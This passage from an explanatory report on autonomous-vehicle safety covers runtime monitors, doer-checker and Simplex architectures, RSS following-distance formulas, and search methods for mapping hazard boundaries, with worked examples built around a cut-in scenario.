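The result closest to the cut-in is for plans that pass within 1 m of another road user, as VAD's did in 12.8% of the test images. An AUROC of 0.70 means the monitor ranked a dangerous plan below a harmless one 30% of the time. Its average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over different thresholds, was about 0.23, so roughly three in four of its alarms would be false. Random alarms would have an average precision of 0.13.

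The audit covers only two networks and simple probes, so a better design might still find useful information inside a network. It also used only recordings, so VAD's plans never moved the car. For now, it is a reason for makers to start with external signals that take little compute, as the EvoEye monitor does, and to require proof that internal access improves on them.

### How many false alarms an hour?

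Henriksson and colleagues proposed comparing monitors by the share of abnormal images they detect when 5% of normal images cause a false positive. A 5% rate is useful for ranking monitors in a laboratory, but it is far too high for the road. A car that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so this rate would produce 1,800 false positives an hour. Even the improved monitor on the laboratory race track, with a rate of 0.125%, would produce 45.

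The number of separate alarms depends on how the flagged images are grouped. If each patch of glare affects ten images in a row, the 1,800 images make up 180 alarms, one every 20 seconds. If the errors are independent, they rarely occur next to each other, and there are about 1,710 alarms. In that case engineers can remove almost all of them by raising an alarm only after three flagged images in a row, which would happen by chance about four times an hour. But real errors are seldom independent, and this rule would not remove the glare alarms, since each lasts ten images.

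The problem is harder because real failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network dangerously mishandles a situation once in 100 hours and that the monitor detects 90% of these cases. If the monitor also raises one false alarm an hour, then 100 hours of driving produce 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm every 111 hours, or one in four million images at ten images a second.

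No experiment described here comes close to that. On the rover's second circuit, the mirror test raised three false alarms in about 14 minutes of normal driving. The simulator results may understate the false alarm rate, because the normal driving used to measure it came from the same recordings that trained the driving network.

### Measuring what a monitor is worth

Detection and false-alarm rates treat all mistakes alike, so missing a parked car on the far side of the road counts as much as missing the car that cuts in. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures based on what happens to the vehicle. Let S be the vehicle's average safety score and M its average progress on its journey, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

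- Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, S(with monitor) − S(without monitor).
- Residual hazard is the hazard that remains, S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor).
- Availability cost is the progress lost because of the monitor, M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard the network would cause without the monitor. If the safety score counts only crashes, the safety gain divided by this total is the monitor's coverage, the share of the network's crashes that it prevents.

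Guerin and colleagues tried the measures in the CARLA simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car had to detect the pedestrian and brake. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. Their monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if an object suddenly appeared in front of it. They first scored each image by whether the monitor caught the detector's errors, then scored the same runs by whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long it kept moving.

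| Method of scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored on individual images, the monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard with little drawback. Those scores did not show that it would prevent only half of the accidents, about four out of eight, and cut the time spent moving by 80 percentage points. A short false alarm hardly changes the per-image score, but in this test it ended the journey, because the car stopped and never drove on. A car that could resume driving would lose much less time. The loss should also be smaller in clear weather, since most of the runs used disturbed images.

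A monitor can make a vehicle less safe. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that checked emergency landing sites for a drone. It sometimes rejected a safe site when the alternative was to cut the motors and parachute down wherever the drone was, and in those cases the safety gain was negative. A car that brakes hard on a false alarm with a lorry close behind could have the same problem, so how much a monitor helps depends partly on what the vehicle does after an alarm.

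## What is a safety envelope, and how does it constrain the network?

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle then does something safe. A safety envelope therefore includes a fallback that takes over when a command would break one of the envelope's fixed limits.

Such a limit can be very simple. The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, a US Army unmanned vehicle with a target weight of 8.5 tonnes and a target speed of 80 km/h, had a separate monitor that shut the vehicle down if it went too fast. A check like this needs the vehicle's speed but no camera images.

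### The argument for a simple checker

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) turned this idea into a general design for self-driving cars. Learned software drives the car, and a separate monitor that uses no machine learning enforces the envelope. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) calls these two parts the "doer" and the "checker". The 2016 design assigns every safety requirement to the checker, so the doer only has to drive well enough to be useful.

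The argument has four steps:

1. The driving network can cause harm only through commands that reach the steering, brakes or motor.
2. Every command passes through the checker, which blocks any that would take the vehicle outside the envelope.
3. If the checker and the fallback work, no mistake by the network can therefore take the vehicle outside the envelope.
4. The checker is a short, conventional program with a written specification, so engineers can verify it with methods that do not work on the network.

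According to this argument, a network failure may reduce the car's availability by making it brake unnecessarily or stop at the roadside, but it doesn't cause a crash. Developers can then concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker.

This would also ease the shortage of test miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one in every 10,000 of those commands. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the network's mistakes, a dangerous command gets through once in ten million hours. No maker could demonstrate that combined rate directly before release, but a test fleet could measure how often the network gives dangerous commands in weeks.

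Koopman and Wagner wrote that such an architecture "seems within reach", but that certifying the learned algorithms themselves remained a significant challenge. They also warned that engineers have to be clever in defining "safe". Koopman advises choosing a region that is smaller than the truly safe one but simpler to describe. For example, a fixed minimum gap rules out some harmless situations, but a few lines of code can check it.

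### Switching while recovery is still possible

A car cannot stop instantly, so a checker that intervenes only once the car is in danger acts too late. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets an untrusted high-performance controller drive only while a simpler, trusted controller could still recover from the current state. The monitor must switch to the trusted controller before recovery becomes impossible.

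In the cut-in, the gap closes at 5 m/s, and the self-driving car needs a gap of about 3.3 m to slow to the other car's speed. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the gap can shrink by 0.5 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch before the gap falls below about 3.8 m, even if the other car holds its speed. If the other car might brake, the monitor has to switch much earlier.

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose recoverable region can be estimated mathematically. A small neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a conventional controller as the trusted backup. The system's state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The index x<sup>T</sup>Px combines these into one number, where P is a matrix calculated for the trusted controller. The index is 0 when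 the pendulum is balanced, and while it is below 1 the trusted controller should be able to rebalance the pendulum.

The monitor switched to the trusted controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when it fell below 0.1. This gap prevented rapid switching between the controllers. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network began to lose control of it, the trusted controller restored its balance.

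Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this out because computing time was short and their estimated region was much smaller than the real one. They also tested points on the region's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the trusted controller recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

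### How much distance is safe?

For a car following another, the envelope can be a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. Under these rules, the car should never cause a crash and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

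The following distance comes from a worst case. The car ahead, travelling at v<sub>l</sub>, brakes as hard as it can, at B, and stops after v<sub>l</sub>²/(2B) metres. The self-driving car, travelling at v, takes a response time ρ to react. During that time it may even be accelerating at a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b, the least braking it can guarantee, and needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. To avoid a collision, the starting gap must be at least

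d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v<sub>l</sub>²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The self-driving car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the self-driving car travels 10.4 m before it brakes and 57.8 m while braking, and the car ahead stops in 25 m, so the gap must be about 43 m. The table shows how the required gap changes with the guaranteed braking, and also gives the gap needed behind the slower car in the cut-in.

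| Guaranteed own braking | Gap behind a car at 20 m/s | The same gap in seconds | Gap behind a car at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 62 m | 3.1 | 73 m |
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 | 54 m |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 14 m | 0.7 | 25 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following this part of RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. It models the cars' continuous motion and their control choices in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine the two. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This supports the fourth step of the argument, that engineers can verify a simple checker, but the proof applies only where the assumptions about speeds, braking and response time hold.

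### The formula in the cut-in

Every gap in the table is longer than 10 m, so the other car violates the required distance by cutting in. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 14 m, leaving the self-driving car 24 m to stop. Even if the self-driving car could also brake at 8 m/s² after half a second, it would need 35 m. No envelope can prevent that crash once the other car has moved over. Under RSS, the driver who cut in so closely would be responsible.

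If the other car instead holds 15 m/s, the envelope can prevent a crash. If the self-driving car keeps its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 4.4 m and then grows again.

The envelope also needs a rule for when to stop braking. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² until the gap satisfies the formula, it slows to about 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a motorway, which could be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. If it stops braking at 13 m/s instead, the gap takes about seven more seconds to grow long enough, and a sudden stop by the car ahead during that time could still cause a crash.

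### What reachability analysis and barrier functions add

The following-distance formula considers only motion along the lane, and only for a car already in it. Reachability analysis calculates every position a vehicle could reach within a given time, including positions to the side. These positions are the vehicle's reachable set. When a car in the next lane starts to drift towards the lane line, its reachable set includes part of the self-driving car's lane, so the envelope can slow the self-driving car before the other car cuts in.

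The same calculation can check a planned trajectory. If the other car has just cut in and can brake at up to 8 m/s², a plan to hold 20 m/s could end in a collision after 1.1 seconds. The envelope can reject the plan or require the car to start braking in time. But the reachable set grows quickly. After two seconds, a car at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s² could be anywhere from 14 to 36 m further on. If the envelope treats all of that as blocked, the self-driving car can hardly move in dense traffic. Nesti and colleagues add that the calculation can need too much memory and processing for a real-time system, especially when the system's state has many variables.

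A control barrier function corrects the network's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Engineers define a function h that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. They require dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant, so h may fall quickly when the car is far from the edge but only slowly when it is near.

For example, let h = d − 1.5v, which asks for a gap d of at least 1.5 seconds, and let α = 0.5. The highest acceleration the car may use is then

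(v<sub>l</sub> − v + 0.5h)/1.5

When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another car at the same speed, the network may accelerate at up to 3.3 m/s². If the car ahead is doing only 15 m/s, the network may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the gap is also down to 35 m, it must brake gently, at 1.7 m/s². But in the original cut-in, with a gap of 10 m, the formula requires braking at 10 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² in the EU text. Engineers therefore have to show that the brakes can always satisfy the condition, or provide a separate fallback for when they cannot.

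### Designing the fallback

Shutting down is a poor fallback for a car on a motorway. Koopman and Wagner propose a "safing mission", like diverting an aircraft to the nearest airport, in which a separate, simpler system takes a few seconds to bring the car to the roadside or stop it in its lane.

The backup system can be cheaper than a second complete driving system because it only has to work for a short time. If it fails once in 1,000 hours of operation, the chance of a failure during a ten-second stop is about one in 360,000. That calculation assumes that whatever disabled the main system hasn't also disabled the backup, for example by cutting a shared power supply.

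A short mission is also easier to specify. But stopping in a lane is safe only if following traffic can avoid the car, and after a crash, the fallback itself can cause harm. The driving experiments below used more varied fallbacks, which limited speed, slowed the car in its lane or steered around an obstacle.

### A rover guarded by lidar

Nesti and colleagues also tested an envelope on a wheeled rover in their laboratory's corridors. A neural network chose the rover's speed and direction. The checker ran in an isolated part of the same computer. It used only lidar data, reduced to the distances ahead and at 45° to each side. As the rover neared an obstacle, the checker capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. After a stop, a person had to approve the restart.

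When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker commanded a stop within one lidar cycle (0.1 seconds). In another test, they simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the checker limited its speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

The experiment shows that a small checker can control a network without analyzing how the network works internally. The researchers report only demonstrations on one 20 m course, so the experiment does not provide a failure rate. Three of the researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the isolation software.

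### Takeovers in simulated traffic

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested a more elaborate design on three end-to-end driving networks in the CARLA simulator. These networks do not supply a dependable list of surrounding objects, so Argus adds its own perception network, which builds an overhead map from the camera images. Argus predicts the movements of all road users over the next three seconds and checks whether they overlap with the car's planned path. By default, it takes over when four of the last five checks show a hazard. A rule-based driver then controls speed and can steer around obstacles, and the driving network regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

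The researchers ran every test twice, once with the learned perception network and once with the simulator's true positions. The table shows collisions per kilometre on the short Bench2Drive routes.

| Driving network | Alone | With Argus, learned perception | With Argus, true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus prevented about half of the collisions. The researchers' headline figure of 64% also counts ignored stop signals and cars that got stuck, and it includes results from 20 longer routes. The cars completed 33–40% of the short routes without a violation, up from 14–17%.

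With true positions, Argus reduced collisions by 57%, only slightly more than the 51% with learned perception, so most of the remaining collisions must have another cause. One may be its predictions, which hold other vehicles' steering and acceleration constant. Another may be the fallback, whose speed formula uses a braking setting of 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. In the cut-in, the formula's target gap would be about 12 m, compared with 54 m under RSS. Perception mattered more for stop signals. Argus prevented about half of these violations with learned perception and all of them with true positions, because a stop sign doesn't move and locating it correctly is most of the task.

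Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the fallback never runs into a vehicle ahead, assuming accurate perception and an accurate model of how vehicles move. Their simulator tests with true positions still produced around four collisions per kilometre, so the proof's assumptions or its conclusion did not cover much of what happened.

The checks could also be too slow. One check took 0.37 seconds on the researchers' computers, almost all of it for perception. If a car's computer were no faster and ran the checks one after another, four checks would take about 1.5 seconds, longer than the 1.3 seconds available in the cut-in.

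### When the car is safe but the command is still wrong

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied commands that cause no immediate danger but make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. They inserted such faults in a simple motorway simulator and ran each method 108 times. Without any check, the car completed 44% of its missions. A Simplex check for collisions and road edges did no better, because the faults did not break its rules. Adding rules for the mission itself raised the completion rate to 73%.

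In further tests, 36 per method, a pretrained neural network gave the commands. The success rate rose from 28% to 75% with the mission rules, but was 25% with the collision check alone.

The results also support switching to the fallback early. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, the car used the fallback about 17 times per run and completed 52% of missions. When the monitor predicted four steps ahead, the car used the fallback about five times per run and completed 72%. Late warnings led to more interventions because the car was already in trouble.

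In all 30 of the failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had activated but the mission still failed. The fallback could only slow the car and keep it in its lane, and traffic was dense in 21 of these runs. In 24, the car also broke a safety limit, for example by getting too close to another vehicle. Both the experiment and Argus suggest that a check that detects most problems can still leave many of them unsolved if the fallback is poor.

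### How Mobileye and Waymo design the check

Mobileye's 2017 design separates planning from sensing. RSS checks the planned manoeuvres, while at least two independent sensing subsystems detect each object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death per billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing.

The smaller number is plausible only if the subsystems fail independently. If a subsystem shows no dangerous miss in 100,000 hours, the 3/n rule bounds its failure rate at about 3 in 100,000 hours. If two subsystems fail independently at that rate, and each miss affects one hour of driving, they both fail in the same hour about 0.9 times in a billion hours. But if even 1% of one subsystem's misses come from something that also makes the other miss, such as heavy spray, the joint rate is at least 300 in a billion. Recordings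 of each subsystem on its own cannot rule out such a small overlap.

Waymo also uses a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against limits from physics and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop", and its vice president of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* points out that stricter safety standards would also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

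However, Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, whereas the checker in Koopman and Wagner's design contains no machine learning. Waymo does not explain in its posts which parts are learned and which are fixed rules. Engineers could still verify the fixed rules by conventional methods, but any learned part needs its own test evidence, for the same reasons the driving network does.

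The layer may also share information with the model it checks. In an earlier post, Waymo says its main AI model produces both trajectories and signals for validating them. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which are easier to check than a bare steering command. But if the model misses the car that cuts in and the checker relies on the same list of objects, the checker will approve a trajectory straight into it. Waymo does not say in these posts what other sensor data the layer uses or how often it intervenes. Waymo's low crash rates are for the whole car, so they do not show how much the layer contributes.

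### The checker may not see the car either

Koopman's 2018 slides already identified perception as the missing part of the argument. They pair planning algorithms with a doer and checker, but put only question marks beside machine-learning-based perception. RSS can reject a dangerous command only if the checker has the correct speeds of the vehicles and the correct distance between them.

A margin can cover small measurement errors. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and the checker measures 21 m/s, the RSS gap it calculates is 2.6 m too short, and engineers can add that distance as a margin. A margin doesn't help if the checker fails to detect the car, because it then has no gap to check.

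Supporters of envelopes reply that the checker can use simpler perception than the network. It can detect something solid 10 m ahead without recognising whether it is a car, a horse or a sofa. For this reason, Nesti and colleagues gave their checker only lidar, which measures distance directly and does not necessarily need a learned model to interpret its data.

This is a good reply for a rover in a corridor, where the checker could discard every lidar point above the rover's height of 0.5 m and treat the rest as obstacles. On a motorway, a car's checker also has to distinguish cars from spray, road debris and the road surface on a hill, at distances of 50 m or more. If it treats every reflection as solid, the car will brake for spray, but if it filters out weak reflections, it may miss a dark car in the rain.

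The claim that the network's failures reduce the car's availability but not its safety is strongest for planning errors. It holds for perception errors only to the extent that the checker can detect objects the network misses.

### Wide margins can make the car unusable

The RSS formula also depends on parameters that somebody has to choose. Suppose the checker assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² and allows a gap of 43 m, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 39 km/h. If the checker always assumes 3 m/s², the car keeps a 62 m gap even on a dry road, and other drivers will keep moving into it, each time making the gap shorter than the required distance.

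Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a very defensive car would confuse other drivers and hold up traffic. They want makers and regulators to agree on the values. The car could also adjust these values to the weather, which would recover some of the lost space but make the checker depend on an estimate of how slippery the road is.

The experiments show the same conflict. Nesti and colleagues used small safety margins at the sides of their rover because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 m wide. Wang and colleagues varied Argus's settings with UniAD on ten routes. When a single hazardous check triggered a takeover, only 30% of takeovers were necessary and the car succeeded on 30% of the routes. When four out of five checks had to be hazardous, 67% of takeovers were necessary and the car succeeded on 60% of the routes. With eight out of ten, Argus missed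 half the violations and success fell to 20%. Ten routes are too few for precise figures, but the car did worse both when Argus was too cautious and when it reacted too late.

### Some hazards have no formula

A rule about gaps and speeds does not cover everything a careful driver would avoid. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. A checker that enforces traffic lights would also block the correct action when a police officer's hand signals override them.

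Engineers can add rules for hazards they can describe. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, a rule against entering restricted areas cut the share of runs in which the car entered one from 31% to 15%. But each new rule makes the checker longer and adds to what it must detect. A rule about burning vehicles needs a fire detector, which will probably be another network. Engineers can instead use simulated failures to learn the envelope's boundary, but they then have to validate the learned boundary.

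Koopman and Wagner reply that the checker has to ensure safety, not correct driving. It doesn't need to know why a lane is dangerous, as long as it keeps the car away from anything it cannot classify as safe. It could handle the burning vehicle by stopping the car well short of any unexplained obstacle. But this works only if the checker notices something unusual, and a car that stops for everything unusual would often block the road. The maker can also restrict the ODD to places where such hazards are rare. The car still relies on the network to handle any hazard the rules don't cover, so the maker needs evidence from testing that the network can do so.

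## Can tests before release draw the boundary that is enforced on the road?

Engineers write an envelope such as the RSS distance by hand, before they run any simulations. A search for dangerous scenarios records which simulated situations ended in a violation and which did not. Some researchers want to turn these records into the limits that a monitor applies at run time. For example, He and Schumann combine statistical analysis at design time with a run-time monitor for a network that uses a camera to guide an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. If this approach works for cars, an envelope could also cover hazards that nobody has a formula for.

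### Pairing a scenario with a network's behaviour

How dangerous a network's mistake is depends on the situation, so a map of the danger has to include both the scenario and the network's outputs. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a search tool built on this idea. Each point in its search space pairs a scenario with a sequence of outputs that a network could give during the run. The tool feeds this sequence to the rest of the driving system in place of the real network's outputs. The run is unsafe if the car breaks a chosen safety requirement.

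In the original cut-in, two points might share the 10 m gap but differ in how quickly the network reports the other car. The self-driving car must start braking within 1.3 seconds, so it stays safe if the network reports the other car at once but crashes if the report comes 1.5 seconds late.

The search generates the behaviours itself, so its results do not depend on any particular network. Sharifi and colleagues want the boundary to apply to future versions of the network as well as the current one. The disadvantage is that some simulations test behaviours that no real network would produce. The researchers argue that including these does no harm because the car will never reach that part of the space.

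### Why the boundary is a probability

A single crash does not show that all similar runs are dangerous. CARLA moves pedestrians at random, and other networks in the car can respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. An earlier tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs, one safe and one unsafe, but such a pair can also turn up in the middle of a mostly safe region.

MLCSHE therefore treats a region as unsafe when the share of unsafe points in it exceeds a threshold p<sub>th</sub>, which was 10% in the experiment. The boundary runs where the share equals the threshold. To judge how close a point is to the boundary, the tool looks at the runs it has already simulated within a set distance of that point. It calculates a confidence interval, from L to U, for the true share of unsafe points there. The fitness is then

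max(|U − p<sub>th</sub>|, |L − p<sub>th</sub>|) / max(p<sub>th</sub>, 1 − p<sub>th</sub>)

and a lower value means the point is closer to the boundary.

Suppose 5 of 50 neighbouring runs were unsafe. The estimated share is exactly 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 4% to 21%, so the fitness is 0.13. With 50 unsafe runs out of 500, the interval narrows to 8–13% and the fitness falls to 0.03. A point therefore gets a low fitness, which is better, only if the share of unsafe runs around it is near 10% and the search has simulated enough neighbouring runs to make the interval narrow.

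### Two populations that evolve together

In the experiment, a point had 29 parameters. Seven described the scenario, including the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians. The other 22 described up to two objects that the network reported. Each object had a label (vehicle or pedestrian), a start and end time, and the position of its box in the camera image at both times. The tool interpolated the positions in between, because boxes it chose separately for each image moved about at random.

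An ordinary genetic algorithm would treat all 29 numbers as one individual. MLCSHE uses cooperative co-evolution, a method from 1994 that splits a large problem into smaller ones. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of behaviours, and repeats these steps:

1. Pair scenarios with behaviours, simulate each new pair and calculate its fitness.
2. Give each scenario and each behaviour the fitness of the best pair it belongs to.
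3. Save a small archive from each population, made up of its best member and some random members that differ enough from one another.
4. Breed new scenarios from the old scenarios and new behaviours from the old behaviours, and add the archives to them.
5. Pair each scenario with the archived behaviours and each behaviour with the archived scenarios, then return to step 1.

Each population has ten members and the tool tries every pair, so the first generation takes 100 simulations. The archives hold at most three members each, so later generations need far fewer pairs. Using the best pair in step 2 also makes sense for this problem. A cut-in may be harmless with nine of the ten behaviours and borderline only with the tenth, in which the network reports the other car 1.2 seconds late, and an average over all ten would hide the borderline case.

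### The experiment with Pylot

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, on city streets in CARLA. The search controlled the outputs of Pylot's obstacle detector. They counted a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead. Every method had 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each, and the researchers repeated every search ten times.

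The table gives the average number of distinct points that each method found near the boundary. Two points counted as distinct if they were more than 20% of the largest possible distance apart.

| Highest fitness that counts as near the boundary | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
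| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

The fitness function explains the zeros in the first row. With 95% intervals, even 1,300 simulations in a single neighbourhood could not bring the fitness below about 0.018. Reaching 0.03 takes about 470 neighbouring runs. The genetic algorithm did better at that level, probably because it kept returning to the same region.

The limit of 0.20 in the last row is too loose. A point in a completely safe region can count as near the boundary, because a share of 0% is only ten percentage points from the threshold. The row for 0.10 is the most informative, because the whole interval has to lie between 1% and 19%. At that limit, MLCSHE found three times as many points as the genetic algorithm. Tuning may explain part of this lead, because the researchers tuned MLCSHE on two standard test problems but used recommended settings for the genetic algorithm.

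### From boundary points to a monitor

Sharifi and colleagues left the monitor for later work. That monitor would have to assess every situation between a few dozen known points in a 29-dimensional space.

The 10% threshold is also far too high for the road, since a region in which 9% of runs end in a violation would count as safe. With a threshold of one run in 1,000, each region would need about 3,000 runs without a violation, by the 3/n rule. At five minutes each, those runs would take 250 hours of simulation.

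A monitor also has to decide partway through a run, with only the first part of the network's output sequence, so it has to predict how the run will continue.

### Forecasting the safety measure

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained a monitor to make this prediction. They did not use boundary points from MLCSHE. Their monitor learned from recordings of simulated runs, and it predicts a safety measure y that is negative while the car meets a requirement and zero or more when it breaks it. For lane keeping,

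y = |distance from the lane centre| − largest permitted distance

The monitor receives the fixed conditions, such as the weather, and the last few seconds of the network's outputs and of y. It predicts a probability distribution of y for each of the next three seconds. Engineers choose a quantile of this distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm if its value reaches zero at any step.

Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 2 m when another vehicle cuts in, so that y is 2 m minus the gap. If the median forecast is a gap of 5 m, the median of y is −3 m, and a monitor set to the median raises no alarm. But if the same forecast includes a 0.5% chance of a gap below 1.5 m, the 99.5% quantile of y is 0.5 m, and a monitor set to that quantile raises the alarm.

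This method needs no access to the network's weights or training data, which helps a carmaker that buys its perception network from a supplier. It also evaluates the network's outputs by their effect on the car. If the network labelled a horse-drawn carriage as a truck but the car kept a safe distance, the monitor would not flag the error.

The driving test used 175 short episodes of lane keeping in the Udacity simulator, in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a type designed for time series, was the most suitable of four forecasting networks. The table shows its results, averaged over 30 training runs. Each violation is a three-second period in which the car broke the limit.

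| Quantile that triggers the alarm | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6 | 12.9 |
| 95% | 12.3 | 55.1 |
| 97.5% | 7.7 | 67.1 |
| 99.5% | 2.2 | 97.1 |

At the 99.5% quantile, the monitor caught 98.5% of roughly 150 violations, but about 40% of its alarms were false.

Sharifi and colleagues also tested the method on 1,996 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. At the same quantile, the monitor caught almost every violation of the rule on distance from the centre line, and 92% of its alarms were correct. The aircraft broke the rule on heading less often. For that rule, the monitor caught 93% of the violations, but only 31% of its alarms were correct.

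The first result may look better than it is. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. Once it was over the limit, it stayed there, so a monitor that receives the current distance has little left to predict. The researchers also trained the monitor on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the later part, so the results do not show how it would perform on a new drive.

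A simulator supplies the true value of y, such as the gap to the car ahead, but a car on the road has to estimate it. If the estimate comes from the same perception network, any car the network misses will also be missing from the forecast.

### Searching for the monitor's own mistakes

If a monitor is trained on randomly chosen runs, its training data may contain few examples of the situations that are hardest for it. EvoEye, which Cheng and colleagues published in July 2026, collects more of them by searching for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong, whether or not the car crashes.

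The monitor is a small network with about 25,000 parameters. It calculates a collision-risk score for the next three seconds from the five latest sets of module messages, which arrive 20 times a second. Its error on a run with n moments is

(1/n) Σ |ŷ<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|

where ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the score and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 during the three seconds before a collision and 0 at all other times.

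If a 20-second run ends in a crash and the monitor gives a score of 0.1 throughout, its error is 0.22. Its error is the same for a harmless 20-second run in which it gives 0.9 for three seconds and 0.1 for the rest. The search can therefore learn from false alarms as well as missed crashes. A search for crashes alone would keep producing crashes that the monitor already predicts.

Cheng and colleagues first train the monitor on six hours of randomly chosen simulations. The algorithm then picks an earlier run at random and checks the monitor's errors on runs with similar parameters. If these errors are large or vary a lot, it will probably simulate a similar scenario. Otherwise it tends to draw a new one from the whole search space. After every 20 runs, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. This loop runs for another six hours.

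### What the search added

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on Apollo in CARLA with two logical scenarios. One was a motorway with six other vehicles, cut-ins and sudden braking, described by 20 parameters. The other was a junction without protected turns, with five other vehicles and ten parameters. They compared the monitor with two fixed rules (time to collision and RSS) and with an autoencoder that received the same messages as the monitor.

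The table shows the share of dangerous moments (those in the three seconds before a collision) at which each monitor raised an alarm. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it raised false alarms at 5% of safe moments in a separate set of runs.

| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
| RSS | 0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| EvoEye's monitor before the search | 48.9% | 64.8% |
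| The same monitor after six more hours of random scenarios | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| The same monitor after six hours of AV-Fuzzer's crash search | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| The same monitor after six hours of EvoEye's search | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 37.8 percentage points is the difference between 48.9% and 11.1% on the motorway, so it comes from the monitor's design, before any search for the monitor's mistakes. The search added 7.5 points on the motorway and 10.2 at the junction.

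Part of the gain at the junction came from more frequent alarms. The published figures imply that false positives there rose from about 4.8% to 6.2% of safe moments. On the motorway the rate stayed at about 7%, so the gain there is more convincing. The other two ways of collecting data made the motorway monitor worse, which suggests that the choice of scenarios matters more than their number.

Cheng and colleagues looked separately at the dangerous moments that the original monitor had missed. After the search, the monitor caught 31% of them on the motorway and 48% at the junction. With random scenarios instead of the search, it caught 14% and 39%.

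### Alarms in runs without a crash

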